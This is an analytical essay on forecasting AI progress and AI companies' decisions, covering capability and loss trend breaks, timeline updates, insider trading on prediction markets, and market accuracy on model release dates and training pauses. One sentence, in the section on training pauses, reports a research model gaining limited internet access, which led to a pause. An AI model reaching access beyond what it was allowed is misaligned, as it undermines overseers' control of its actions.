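A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, which is close to the worst possible. Forecasters could have avoided that mistake without guessing a chief executive's mood. The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions.

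The participants made the opposite mistake about clean technology, where they expected faster progress than occurred. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, their medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Forecasters therefore can't correct for their errors by assuming that technology generally moves faster than people expect.

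One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer depends both on what AI can do by then and on what Bostrom chooses to say about it.

An older contest had similar results. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. An analysis of the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 found no overall bias toward fast or slow progress, but the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. When forecasts were too optimistic, the true value usually fell in the lowest tenth of the range the crowd thought possible.

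About 70% of the crowd's forecasts scored better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. The analysis used a logarithmic score that gives the even spread zero and better forecasts higher numbers. The average was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the AI questions closed to forecasts more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. Still, forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead, so how far ahead people were forecasting doesn't alone explain the weak scores. Some of the questions were also poor measures of AI progress. The computing questions included some about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

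These tests are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the Metaculus answers came before or soon after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and forecasters in 2022 had few years of comparable data to extrapolate from. By 2026 forecasters had longer records and better measures, but the trends had begun to change.

### Trends that broke in 2026

For most of 2026, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November 2026. Extending the trend from the previous December gives about 168 for that date, and the trend would have reached 174 about five months later.

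The miss is clear but small. Scores on the index typically have a margin of error of about three points, and Bogaart and colleagues stress that the result is a single data point. The Manifold traders also did better than the line, because they put most of their probability on 170 or more.

Someone who plans for a score of 168 and gets 174 still has a roughly correct picture of the world, but someone who plans for a signature and gets a veto does not. Part of this advantage of trend forecasts comes from how people phrase the question. If someone had asked whether the top score would pass 170 by 9 November, the straight-line forecast would have been no, and the correct answer would have been yes.

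The trend that broke in November had itself begun with an earlier break. Before companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, the top score rose by only about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who extended that earlier trend in the summer of 2024 would have expected a rise of about 14 points by late 2026, but the actual rise was more than 40. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. On the fourth, which is based on unusual programming tasks, progress continued at a steady rate, perhaps because the test allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

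A much sharper break appeared in November in data about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, which meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, seven times as fast. Over nine months, the old line gives a fall of less than 0.02 and the new one about 0.12.

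Researchers disagree about why the loss fell so steeply. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests as the default explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed improvements all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved through later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the fall may continue or get steeper. The data so far fit both explanations, which lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

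The choice of measure also matters, because one measure of AI progress can speed up sevenfold while another stays close to its previous trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers published a note on 5 December about why OpenAI's loss data broke from trend when the Epoch index and another capability index did not. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional text they write while working on a problem.

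Growth trends can also slow. Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for two more years would have expected additions to grow 36-fold, whereas at the actual rate they grew about sixfold. The forecaster would have been right that additions would keep growing very fast, but would have overestimated them by a factor of nearly six.

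### A revised forecast

Updates from the AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, show how quickly such breaks can change a careful forecast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

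Less than three months later, the group made a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

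Their main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. This is strong evidence against the model if METR's central estimate is right. But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and at the lower end the August model's error would be much smaller.

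The new forecasts use several methods, and their dates span about 16 months even though they all come from the same authors in the same week. Extending recent progress in "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated gives late 2027. Extending companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their staff gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate. Most of the disagreement comes from choosing which quantity to extend and whether to extend it as a line or a curve, and the trend data don't determine those choices.

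### Decisions inside the trend

The averaging argument treats a trend as the sum of many independent contributions, but few companies contribute to the top of the Epoch index. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models that set the record between September 2024 and June 2026 in Epoch AI's table. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer was still adding to in late 2026, argues that the speed-up of 2024 happened at OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up. On this account, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale training of reasoning models. The apparent industry trend would then largely be the record of whichever company is ahead, including its decisions about what to work on.

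Competition still partly protects the trend from any one company's decisions. At the end of April 2026, the top score was about 162, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Without OpenAI's models, the top score in the same table would have been about 156, from Claude Opus 4.7. At 14 points a year, that gap is about five months of progress. The estimate is rough, because other companies learned from OpenAI's reasoning models and might have moved more slowly without them, but it suggests that a pause by one company has a limited effect on the top score. After OpenAI's two-week pause in August, its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, still set a record of 169 before Fable 5.2 passed it.

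A joint decision would be different, because it would remove the substitutes. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea as a commitment by companies not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The loss curve would then flatten at the limit for as long as they kept to the agreement. Anyone who extends the present curve through 2027 is therefore also predicting that the companies won't agree to such limits, or won't keep to them.

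Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods fully. If one company then broke the agreement, or everyone relaxed it, progress could be very fast for a while and might return close to the original trend. They also think that later stages of training could keep improving models under the limit. Capability might rise slowly and then jump, and the date of the jump could depend on a single company's choice.

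Lifland and colleagues deal with this problem by making their November forecasts conditional. The dates hold "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the same post urges companies to pause or slow down. This is a sensible way to separate a forecast about technology from a forecast about decisions. But a reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to put the two back together:

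P(event) = P(no slowdown) × P(event if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(event if slowdown)

The middle of their range is a 50% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 if nobody slows down. As an illustration, we can assume that a substantial slowdown would cut this to 5%. If the chance of a slowdown is 10%, the overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 46%. If the chance of a slowdown is 50%, it is about 28%.

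The difference of 18 points is large but smaller than the 30-point width of the authors' range for the case without a slowdown, so for this question uncertainty about the technology matters at least as much as uncertainty about the decision. A forecaster who thinks nobody can give a sensible probability for a slowdown can still publish the conditional forecast, but can narrow the overall probability only to between 5% and 50%.

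## The view that the limit is inside information

Companies and governments often settle a decision before they announce it. Some OpenAI staff knew about the company's August pause before it was disclosed, while outsiders could only guess. Supporters of a third view think this is usual, and argue that the accuracy of outsiders' forecasts depends mostly on how much insiders leak or deliberately signal.

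Even a decision that one person can make freely can be predictable to someone who has heard about it. A US president, for example, can pardon people without anyone's consent. In the last hours of the Biden administration, an anonymous trader made about $300,000 on Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, by betting correctly on four pardons, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*. The bets don't prove that the trader had inside knowledge, but it would be hard to pick four pardons from base rates.

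Suppose a company has secretly settled a large set of yes-or-no questions, 60% of them as yes. An outsider who knows only that rate will score 0.24 on average. If the outsider learns the answers to a share L of the questions, and yeses and noes are equally likely to leak, the expected score is:

L × 0 + (1 − L) × 0.24

Compared with the base rate, the outsider's skill score is 1 − (1 − L) = L, the share of decisions the outsider has heard about. A crowd with a skill score of 25% may therefore have heard about a quarter of the decisions in advance and have no special judgment about the rest.

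A lack of inside information can limit forecasts of a decision only once somebody has made the decision or begun preparing it. Tetlock found that access to classified information did not separate good forecasters from bad ones. This is some evidence against the view, though secrets are less useful for questions about events years away, which nobody has decided yet.

### Hanson's case for letting insiders trade

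If insiders hold the missing information, an obvious remedy is to pay them for it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped develop a scoring rule that many prediction markets use, has argued for this for decades. In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, Hanson (2007) discusses how to find out what is going on inside a company. The most valuable facts, such as when a project will finish, are in people's heads, and asking for them doesn't work well because the people who know can gain by keeping quiet or lying. A market rewards them for revealing what they know, and they lose money if they bet on a falsehood. The organiser doesn't need to know who has the information.

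Hanson also argues that a market needs only a few informed traders to produce a useful price. In every field comparison he knew of in 2007, markets were at least as accurate as the alternative. Orange juice futures, for example, improved on official weather forecasts. But most of these comparisons were about sales, weather or elections, so they don't show how well a market can uncover a secret decision.

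Hanson still held this position in April 2026, telling Roytburg, "You want them trading." He compares insider trading with journalism, which also reveals things organisations want to keep secret. By this reasoning, a law that bans officials from trading on prediction markets should also ban them from talking to reporters. Hanson accepts that organisations can use contracts to protect their secrets, and doesn't dispute that a soldier's bet on a coming raid puts the operation at risk. The comparison with journalism is weakest in such cases, because an editor can hold a story until the troops are safe, while a large trade can alert other people immediately.

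Insiders' profits come from other traders. In a 2024 statement, Hanson favoured letting insiders trade "even if that discourages other people from betting", because he considered accurate prices the priority (quoted in murmurationstwo, *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*). Critics reply that prices won't stay accurate if other traders leave.

### How an informed trade moves a price

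Suppose an employee knows that their company will launch a new model on Thursday. A contract pays $1 if the launch happens by Saturday. Other traders offer 1,000 contracts at 20 cents, 1,000 at 25 cents, 1,000 at 30 cents and more at 35 cents. The employee buys the first 3,000 for $750 and will make a profit of $2,250. The cheapest remaining offer is 35 cents, which implies a 35% chance of a launch, up from 20%.

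If the other traders think the buyer was guessing, they will sell more contracts and push the price back down. If they suspect that the buyer knows something, they will withdraw their offers or buy contracts themselves, and the price will stay up or keep rising.

Market makers, who offer to buy and sell at all times, have to make this judgment constantly. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* traces the standard analysis to the economists Bagehot, Copeland and Galai, and Glosten and Milgrom. In a simple version, a share π of traders are insiders, who buy if the answer is yes and sell if it is no. Everyone else buys or sells at random, half the time each. The chance that the next order is a purchase is then (1 + π)/2 if the answer is yes and (1 − π)/2 if it is no. Each purchase should therefore multiply the odds of yes by:

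(1 + π) ÷ (1 − π)

If 10% of traders are insiders, this factor is about 1.22. One purchase raises a 20% probability to 23.4%, and seven in a row raise it to just over 50%. If half the traders are insiders, the factor is 3, and two purchases raise the same 20% probability to 69%. So an informed trade moves the price most when people already suspect that insiders are trading. This gives insiders a reason to hide, for example by splitting a large order among new accounts.

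### Why market makers widen the spread

A market maker who bought and sold at 20 cents would lose money to every insider. To break even, they have to charge buyers a price equal to the probability of yes given that somebody wants to buy, and pay sellers a lower price, equal to the probability of yes given that somebody wants to sell. The difference between the two prices is the spread.

| Share of insiders | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at | Spread |
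|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0¢ | 20.0¢ | 0¢ |
| 10% | 17.0¢ | 23.4¢ | 6.4¢ |
| 25% | 13.0¢ | 29.4¢ | 16.4¢ |
| 50% | 7.7¢ | 42.9¢ | 35.2¢ |

*Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) treats this effect as a basic requirement for any sensible market maker and derives a spread that rises linearly with the share of insiders. The simple model here gives the same result when the starting probability is 50%.

A wide spread keeps out people who have useful but imperfect information. An analyst with no inside knowledge might work out from public evidence that the chance of a launch is 30%. If 10% of traders are insiders, the analyst can buy at 23.4 cents, expects to gain 6.6 cents a contract, and helps to move the price toward 30%. If half are insiders, the analyst would have to pay 42.9 cents to buy and would get only 7.7 cents for selling. Either trade would lose money on average, so the analyst stays out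 and the analysis doesn't affect the price. As *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) explains, Copeland and Galai showed that informed traders stay out when their advantage is smaller than the spread.

Insider trading can make one price accurate but later prices worse. After losing to insiders on several launches, casual traders may leave. Insiders then make up a larger share of the remaining traders, so market makers widen the spread or quit. When a question comes up that no insider can answer yet, few analysts will be there to estimate it. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach, 2026) quotes the economist Eric Zitzewitz as saying that prediction markets "require loads of uninformed investors to function".

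Some evidence points the other way. In simulations for *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), market makers' profits tended to rise as more of the market became informed, because past prices became a better guide to future ones. Insiders did the most harm when the price was far from the true value. This is the situation shortly before a surprise announcement, so the result supports Hanson's case more for questions that many informed people follow than for secret decisions. Traders also haven't deserted prediction markets overall. Dubach puts the weekly volume on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi at over $6 billion in early 2026, after several well-publicised insider cases. But the total could be that high even if many traders had left small markets, such as those on a single company's launch date.

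Hanson's 2007 paper suggests a compromise in which well-informed traders must announce their trades in advance, perhaps by an hour. In the launch example, sellers would withdraw their cheap offers after the employee's announcement, which would raise the price and greatly reduce their losses. But the employee would also earn less for revealing the secret, and nobody breaking a confidentiality agreement will want to announce it.

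### Bets on AI companies' plans

In early December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing is suspicious, but a trader who believed a public rumour would have made the same bets. Some accounts will also win by luck whatever the launch date, and people tend to investigate only the winners.

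There is firmer evidence that at least one OpenAI employee traded on company secrets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report on an internal message from Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications. Simo told staff that the employee had used confidential OpenAI information in connection with outside prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the trades were related to GPT-5.2.

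Larger bets came before the launch of OpenAI's web browser. The data company Unusual Whales found that 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome in the preceding 40 hours, according to Intelligibberish's *Prediction Markets Have an Insider Trading Problem*. Thirteen new accounts betting correctly within two days is harder to explain by chance than four modest wins, though it doesn't prove inside knowledge.

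Prosecutors have also charged an employee of another AI developer. In May 2026 they accused Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, of using Google's confidential search data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). The bets were on which people would top Google's list of the year's most popular searches. Dubach reports that the account involved had earlier made over $150,000 from bets on when Google would launch its Gemini 3.0 model.

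These cases show that information about AI companies' plans probably reaches the market, but not that it moves the price early enough to help anyone else. An insider who wants to buy cheaply prefers the public forecast to stay wrong until the last moment.

### Bets on military operations

On the evening of 2 January 2026, a Polymarket account less than a week old bet over $20,000 that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela by the end of the month. Dubach reports that President Trump ordered the military operation less than an hour after the last bet, and US forces had captured Maduro by 4:21 the next morning. The account had staked $33,934 in 13 bets and got back $436,759. It paid an average of about 8 cents for each dollar it received, so the market's implied probability for the correct outcome was roughly 8%.

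In April prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant who allegedly helped plan the raid. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. He is charged with unlawful use of confidential government information, theft of such information, commodities fraud, wire fraud and an unlawful money transaction. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

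If the allegations and the reported timing are right, the bettor knew about the preparations for the raid but placed the bets before President Trump ordered it. Trump could still have cancelled it. Inside information of this kind improves a bettor's odds, but even a well-placed insider would have needed to forecast the president's final decision.

A similar thing happened before the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) report that six new accounts made about $1.2 million by betting on the attack, some of it by buying at 10 cents. One account placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of an attack. A forecast of 17% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.69. If these traders were insiders, they had done little to correct the public forecast by about an hour before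 the news.

### Enforcement and new rules

US insider trading law was written for securities, and most prediction market contracts are probably not securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, relies instead on Rule 180.1, an anti-fraud rule. The CFTC reads the rule as prohibiting people from trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. Mitts and Ofir noted in March 2026 that the CFTC had never tested this reading on prediction markets in a contested case. The CFTC has since brought civil complaints alongside the criminal charges against Van Dyke and Spagnuolo.

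Haugh, Holden and Turk, in *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, want the law to ban trading on misused secrets and rigging an event one has bet on, but to allow any advantage acquired lawfully. Their example is a 21-year-old who stood outside the stadium before the 2026 Super Bowl, timed the rehearsals of the national anthem, and reportedly made over $50,000 betting on its length. Someone who noticed a company testing an unreleased model on a public website would be in much the same position. This rule would keep some of the accuracy that Hanson wants, but would lose whatever only employees and officials know.

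Roytburg reports that by April 2026 the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket had both barred people from trading on contracts tied to their employers, and that Kalshi had fined and suspended three congressional candidates who bet on their own races.

The CFTC approved two more rules in late 2026. One makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities, and the new reporting system starts on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). The other, approved on 4 December, sets out how the CFTC will judge contracts related to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts. It takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). Contracts on military raids could fall under the second rule, but model releases and training pauses are not among the listed subjects, so the identity rule and the exchanges'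 own bans matter more for those.

### Central banks and deliberate openness

Central banks generally want people to expect their decisions, unlike a company that hides a launch date from its rivals or an army that hides a raid from its target. US Federal Reserve officials give speeches about where interest rates may go, and the Fed's rate-setting committee meets on a published schedule. If the limit on forecasting is inside information, outsiders should predict these decisions very well.

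Dubach summarises *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper by Diercks, Katz and Wright. It reports that on the day before every Federal Reserve rate meeting since 2022, the outcome Kalshi's traders considered most likely was the one the committee chose.

With eight regular meetings a year, that is roughly 30 correct predictions in a row. If the favourite had a 90% chance each time, the chance of 30 in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. With a 98% chance, it would be about 55%. So by the day before a meeting, the decision was probably close to certain for anyone who had been following the Fed.

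Most of this day-before accuracy probably comes from the Fed's own guidance, since by then officials have had weeks to correct any expectation they don't share. To show forecasting skill of their own, traders would have to beat a rule that predicts whatever the latest official statements imply. A perfect record also doesn't measure how confident the traders were, because a correct favourite counts the same at 51% as at 99%.

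Forecasts made earlier are a better test. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's average error was similar to that of the professional forecasters the New York Fed surveys. The committee can't have settled its decision that far ahead, because it depends on inflation and employment figures that don't exist yet. Forecasters have to predict both the economy and the Fed's response to it, although past guidance helps with the response.

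Traders used both kinds of information to forecast the Fed's July 2025 meeting. They responded to guidance when two Fed governors gave speeches, and the implied chance of a rate cut moved to about 25% within hours. It dropped when the June employment report was stronger than expected, a change that required traders to work out what new economic data would mean for the committee.

An AI company could make its pauses more predictable in the same way, by publishing the conditions for a pause and regularly reporting how close it is to meeting them. Outsiders would then rely less on leaks and could focus on forecasting whether the conditions will be met.

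### Accuracy before the announcement

The three views imply different patterns in forecast accuracy as an announcement approaches. If inside information is the limit, forecasts should be little better than base rates until somebody prepares or makes the decision, and then improve as the news leaks. Removing insiders' trades should eliminate most of that improvement. If ordinary methods work, forecasters should show some skill months ahead, and that skill should remain when insiders' trades are removed. If single choices are unpredictable, even the people who will make the decision should forecast it badly until they make it. Researchers could test this last prediction by regularly asking a company's staff for private probabilities and comparing their accuracy with that of outsiders' forecasts.

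Evidence from Polymarket as a whole suggests that insiders aren't the main source of its accuracy. *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, by Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, studied 1.72 million accounts and found that about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the correct outcome, according to the Jerusalem Post. It also flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and then stopped trading. Crypto.news reports that these suspected insiders moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but in too few markets to explain the exchange's overall accuracy. This is evidence against the view as a general claim about prediction markets, but it is weaker evidence about secret decisions, where insider accounts would be most useful.

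Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to measure leaks in such markets directly. The method calculates how much of a price's total move happened before the event became public:

Leakage = (price just before the event − opening price) ÷ (final price − opening price)

If a contract opens at 40 cents, stands at 55 cents just before the event and pays $1, the leakage is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. Nechepurenko started with 12,708 Polymarket markets on military, corporate and regulatory events, but could calculate a score for only 88. Only 12 of those scores stayed stable when the assumed time of the event changed slightly. The median score was negative in every group, so prices typically moved away from the correct answer before the event. This is partly because probabilities normally fall as a deadline approaches. Correcting for this brought the score for recent formal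 regulatory decisions close to zero, but the scores for other recent groups stayed negative.

These results show no sign of widespread leaks but can't rule them out. The method could score only one of 32 markets in documented insider cases, partly because terms such as "strike" and "custody" made it hard to say exactly when the event happened.

Removing insiders' trades is also harder than deleting a few accounts, because other traders copy suspicious bets. Dubach reports that one automated copier turned $5,700 into $80,000 during the Maduro episode. A researcher would have to remove the copied trades too, or stop the comparison at the first suspicious bet. Another approach is to compare forecasts from before and after the exchanges banned employee trading. If inside information caused much of the late accuracy on AI release dates, forecasts in the last few days before a launch should have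 become less accurate after the bans, while forecasts made months ahead should have stayed about the same.

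## How well AI companies' decisions have been forecast

Most of the forecasts on record are of model release dates, because exchanges list contracts on nearly every major model and the outcome is usually known within weeks. For OpenAI's recent models, traders' prices were mostly accurate in the last few days before a release, but a few weeks earlier they were on average no better than a coin toss. Forecasts of pauses, restructurings and stock market listings are fewer and harder to score.

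### Release dates

Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by 10 August 2025 had 1,481 traders and $3 million in trading volume, according to the data site Struct. The rules required public access, so a closed test would not have counted. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025) gives a price of 75% in launch week, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The price had risen after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared on a podcast and posted on X, and after leaks to the press.

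Traders also relied on a leak when forecasting the release of GPT-5.5. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reports that the market's probability of a release by 30 April 2026 rose from 89% to 98.9% after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The contract soon reached 100% (Value The Markets, *Market Insights on the Launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5*). In both cases, the accurate late price mostly reflected information that had already come out of the company.

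Traders did much worse on GPT-5.6. On 20 May, Polymarket traders gave a 67% chance of a release by 8 June, according to Orrery's price-tracking page *GPT-5.6 released by June 8, 2026?*. OpenAI offered a preview on 26 June and released the model generally on 9 July. Sunil (2026) notes in *OpenAI to launch the much-anticipated GPT-5.6 following delayed rollout* that the launch followed a government review. A forecaster who studied only OpenAI's habits would have missed that the government could now delay the release.

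By 23 June, traders were nearly sure that OpenAI would release the model soon but very unsure of the date. The price was 94% in Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 31, 2026?* and 47% in Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 10, 2026?* (2026). Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, show how to split such prices into two parts:

P(by a date) = P(by the last deadline) × P(by that date, if by the last deadline)

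Traders gave GPT-5.6 a 94% chance of being released by the end of July and, if it was, a 50% chance of being released by 10 July. Together these give a 47% chance of release by 10 July (0.94 × 0.50 = 0.47). Around 1 July, traders gave only a 13% chance to 9 July, the actual release date (Orrery, *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 9, 2026?*).

Fan and colleagues applied this method to Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts and found that only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. One day before the first public report, prices correctly predicted 56% of 208 unscheduled events, compared with all 51 central bank decisions. Their sample includes no AI companies, but a surprise model launch is more like an unscheduled event than a central bank meeting, so one would expect weak forecasts of launch dates.

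In December 2025, bettors gave GPT-6 a 49% chance of launching by the end of June 2026 (Kubinec, *Prediction markets*), but it missed that date. In April, the price for a release by 30 September was 57%, with only $141 traded in a day (Orrery, *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?*, 2026), and in July it reached about 78%. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had slowed the release of the model, GPT-6 Astra, because of possible cybersecurity risks. Traders still gave a 72% chance of a release by the end of September, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？*, 2026). OpenAI began releasing the model in phases on 3 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

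| Contract (2026) | Price weeks before the deadline | Price on 2 September | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 by 8 June | 67% (20 May) | – | No |
| GPT-5.6 by 10 July | 47% (23 June) | – | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 by 31 July | 94% (23 June) | – | Yes |
| Astra by 15 September | 59% (19 August) | 97.7% | Yes |
| Astra by 30 September | 72% (19 August) | 98.5% (Kalshi) | Yes |
| GPT-6 by 15 September | 21% (15 August) | 87.5% | Yes |

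The six earlier prices have an average Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Without the last contract, the average is 0.20. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* reports that people traded less than $11 on that contract in a day. The three prices from the day before Astra's launch average about 0.005. These six contracts depend on only two releases, so they are weak evidence of how well traders forecast in general.

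The outcomes for Astra also count the start of the phased rollout as the release. OpenAI gives 7 October as the date it rolled out GPT-6 to everyone, so a contract that required access for every user would have resolved no for both September deadlines.

### A bet on a name

The contracts on GPT-6 also depended on what OpenAI would call its model. Kalshi ran one set of contracts on the release of Astra under any name, and another on "a model called GPT-6 or greater". Hari (2026), in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, divided the second price by the first to estimate the chance that the model would be called GPT-6. On the afternoon of 2 September, the prices for a release before October were about 98.5% for Astra under any name and 88% for GPT-6, so traders gave the name a chance of about 89%.

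The price of the GPT-6 contract had been about 19 cents at 11 a.m. that day and passed 80 cents an hour and a half later, although OpenAI had published nothing that day. Hari also gave six language models the rules and the public evidence, but no prices. Their median probability for the name GPT-6 was 39%. Their answers mentioned that OpenAI had always written "Astra" in its posts and had recently preferred names like GPT-5.5 to new whole numbers.

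The next day OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. On the name, the afternoon price scores about 0.01, the panel 0.37 and the morning price about 0.65 (lower is better), so the traders beat the panel in the afternoon but would have lost to it that morning. Hari argued that such a large price move without a public statement showed only that the crowd was convinced. But the crowd was right, perhaps because somebody had learned the name.

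### Pauses in training

Traders had considered a safety pause before OpenAI's first one, but Kalshi's June price implied only a 10% chance. If the August pause counts, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Kalshi contract can't be used to test forecasts of this second pause, because the first was enough to settle it. By mid-August there had been one pause in roughly eight months, or 0.125 a month, which implies about a 43% chance of another before the end of the year. An estimate based on one event is very uncertain, but in August it was a better starting point than the June price.

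On 10 October, Polymarket posted that there was a "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). With 21 days left, that probability implies a rate of about 0.74 a month, nearly 50 times the rate implied by the June price, which covered four companies. Traders may have expected Anthropic to follow OpenAI, whose pause had just ended, or they may have been betting that even a brief stop would count as a pause.

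The post did not define a pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which makes a long halt to all its work in October unlikely but doesn't rule out a short pause in one training run. The 40% forecast scores 0.16 if the contract resolved no and 0.36 if it resolved yes. A pause of a few hours would barely affect a company's chip orders, so 24/7 Wall St. seems to have overstated the risk when it told investors that a pause of any duration would hit chip and power suppliers first.

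### Leadership, restructuring and listings

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Four of the six directors made the decision without telling the other two, so outsiders had almost no evidence that it was coming. If one chief executive in eight leaves each year, the chance of a departure in any given week is about 0.25%, and an outsider would have had little basis for a much higher estimate. Altman's return five days later was easier to foresee, because nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had by then threatened to leave unless the board reversed its decision.

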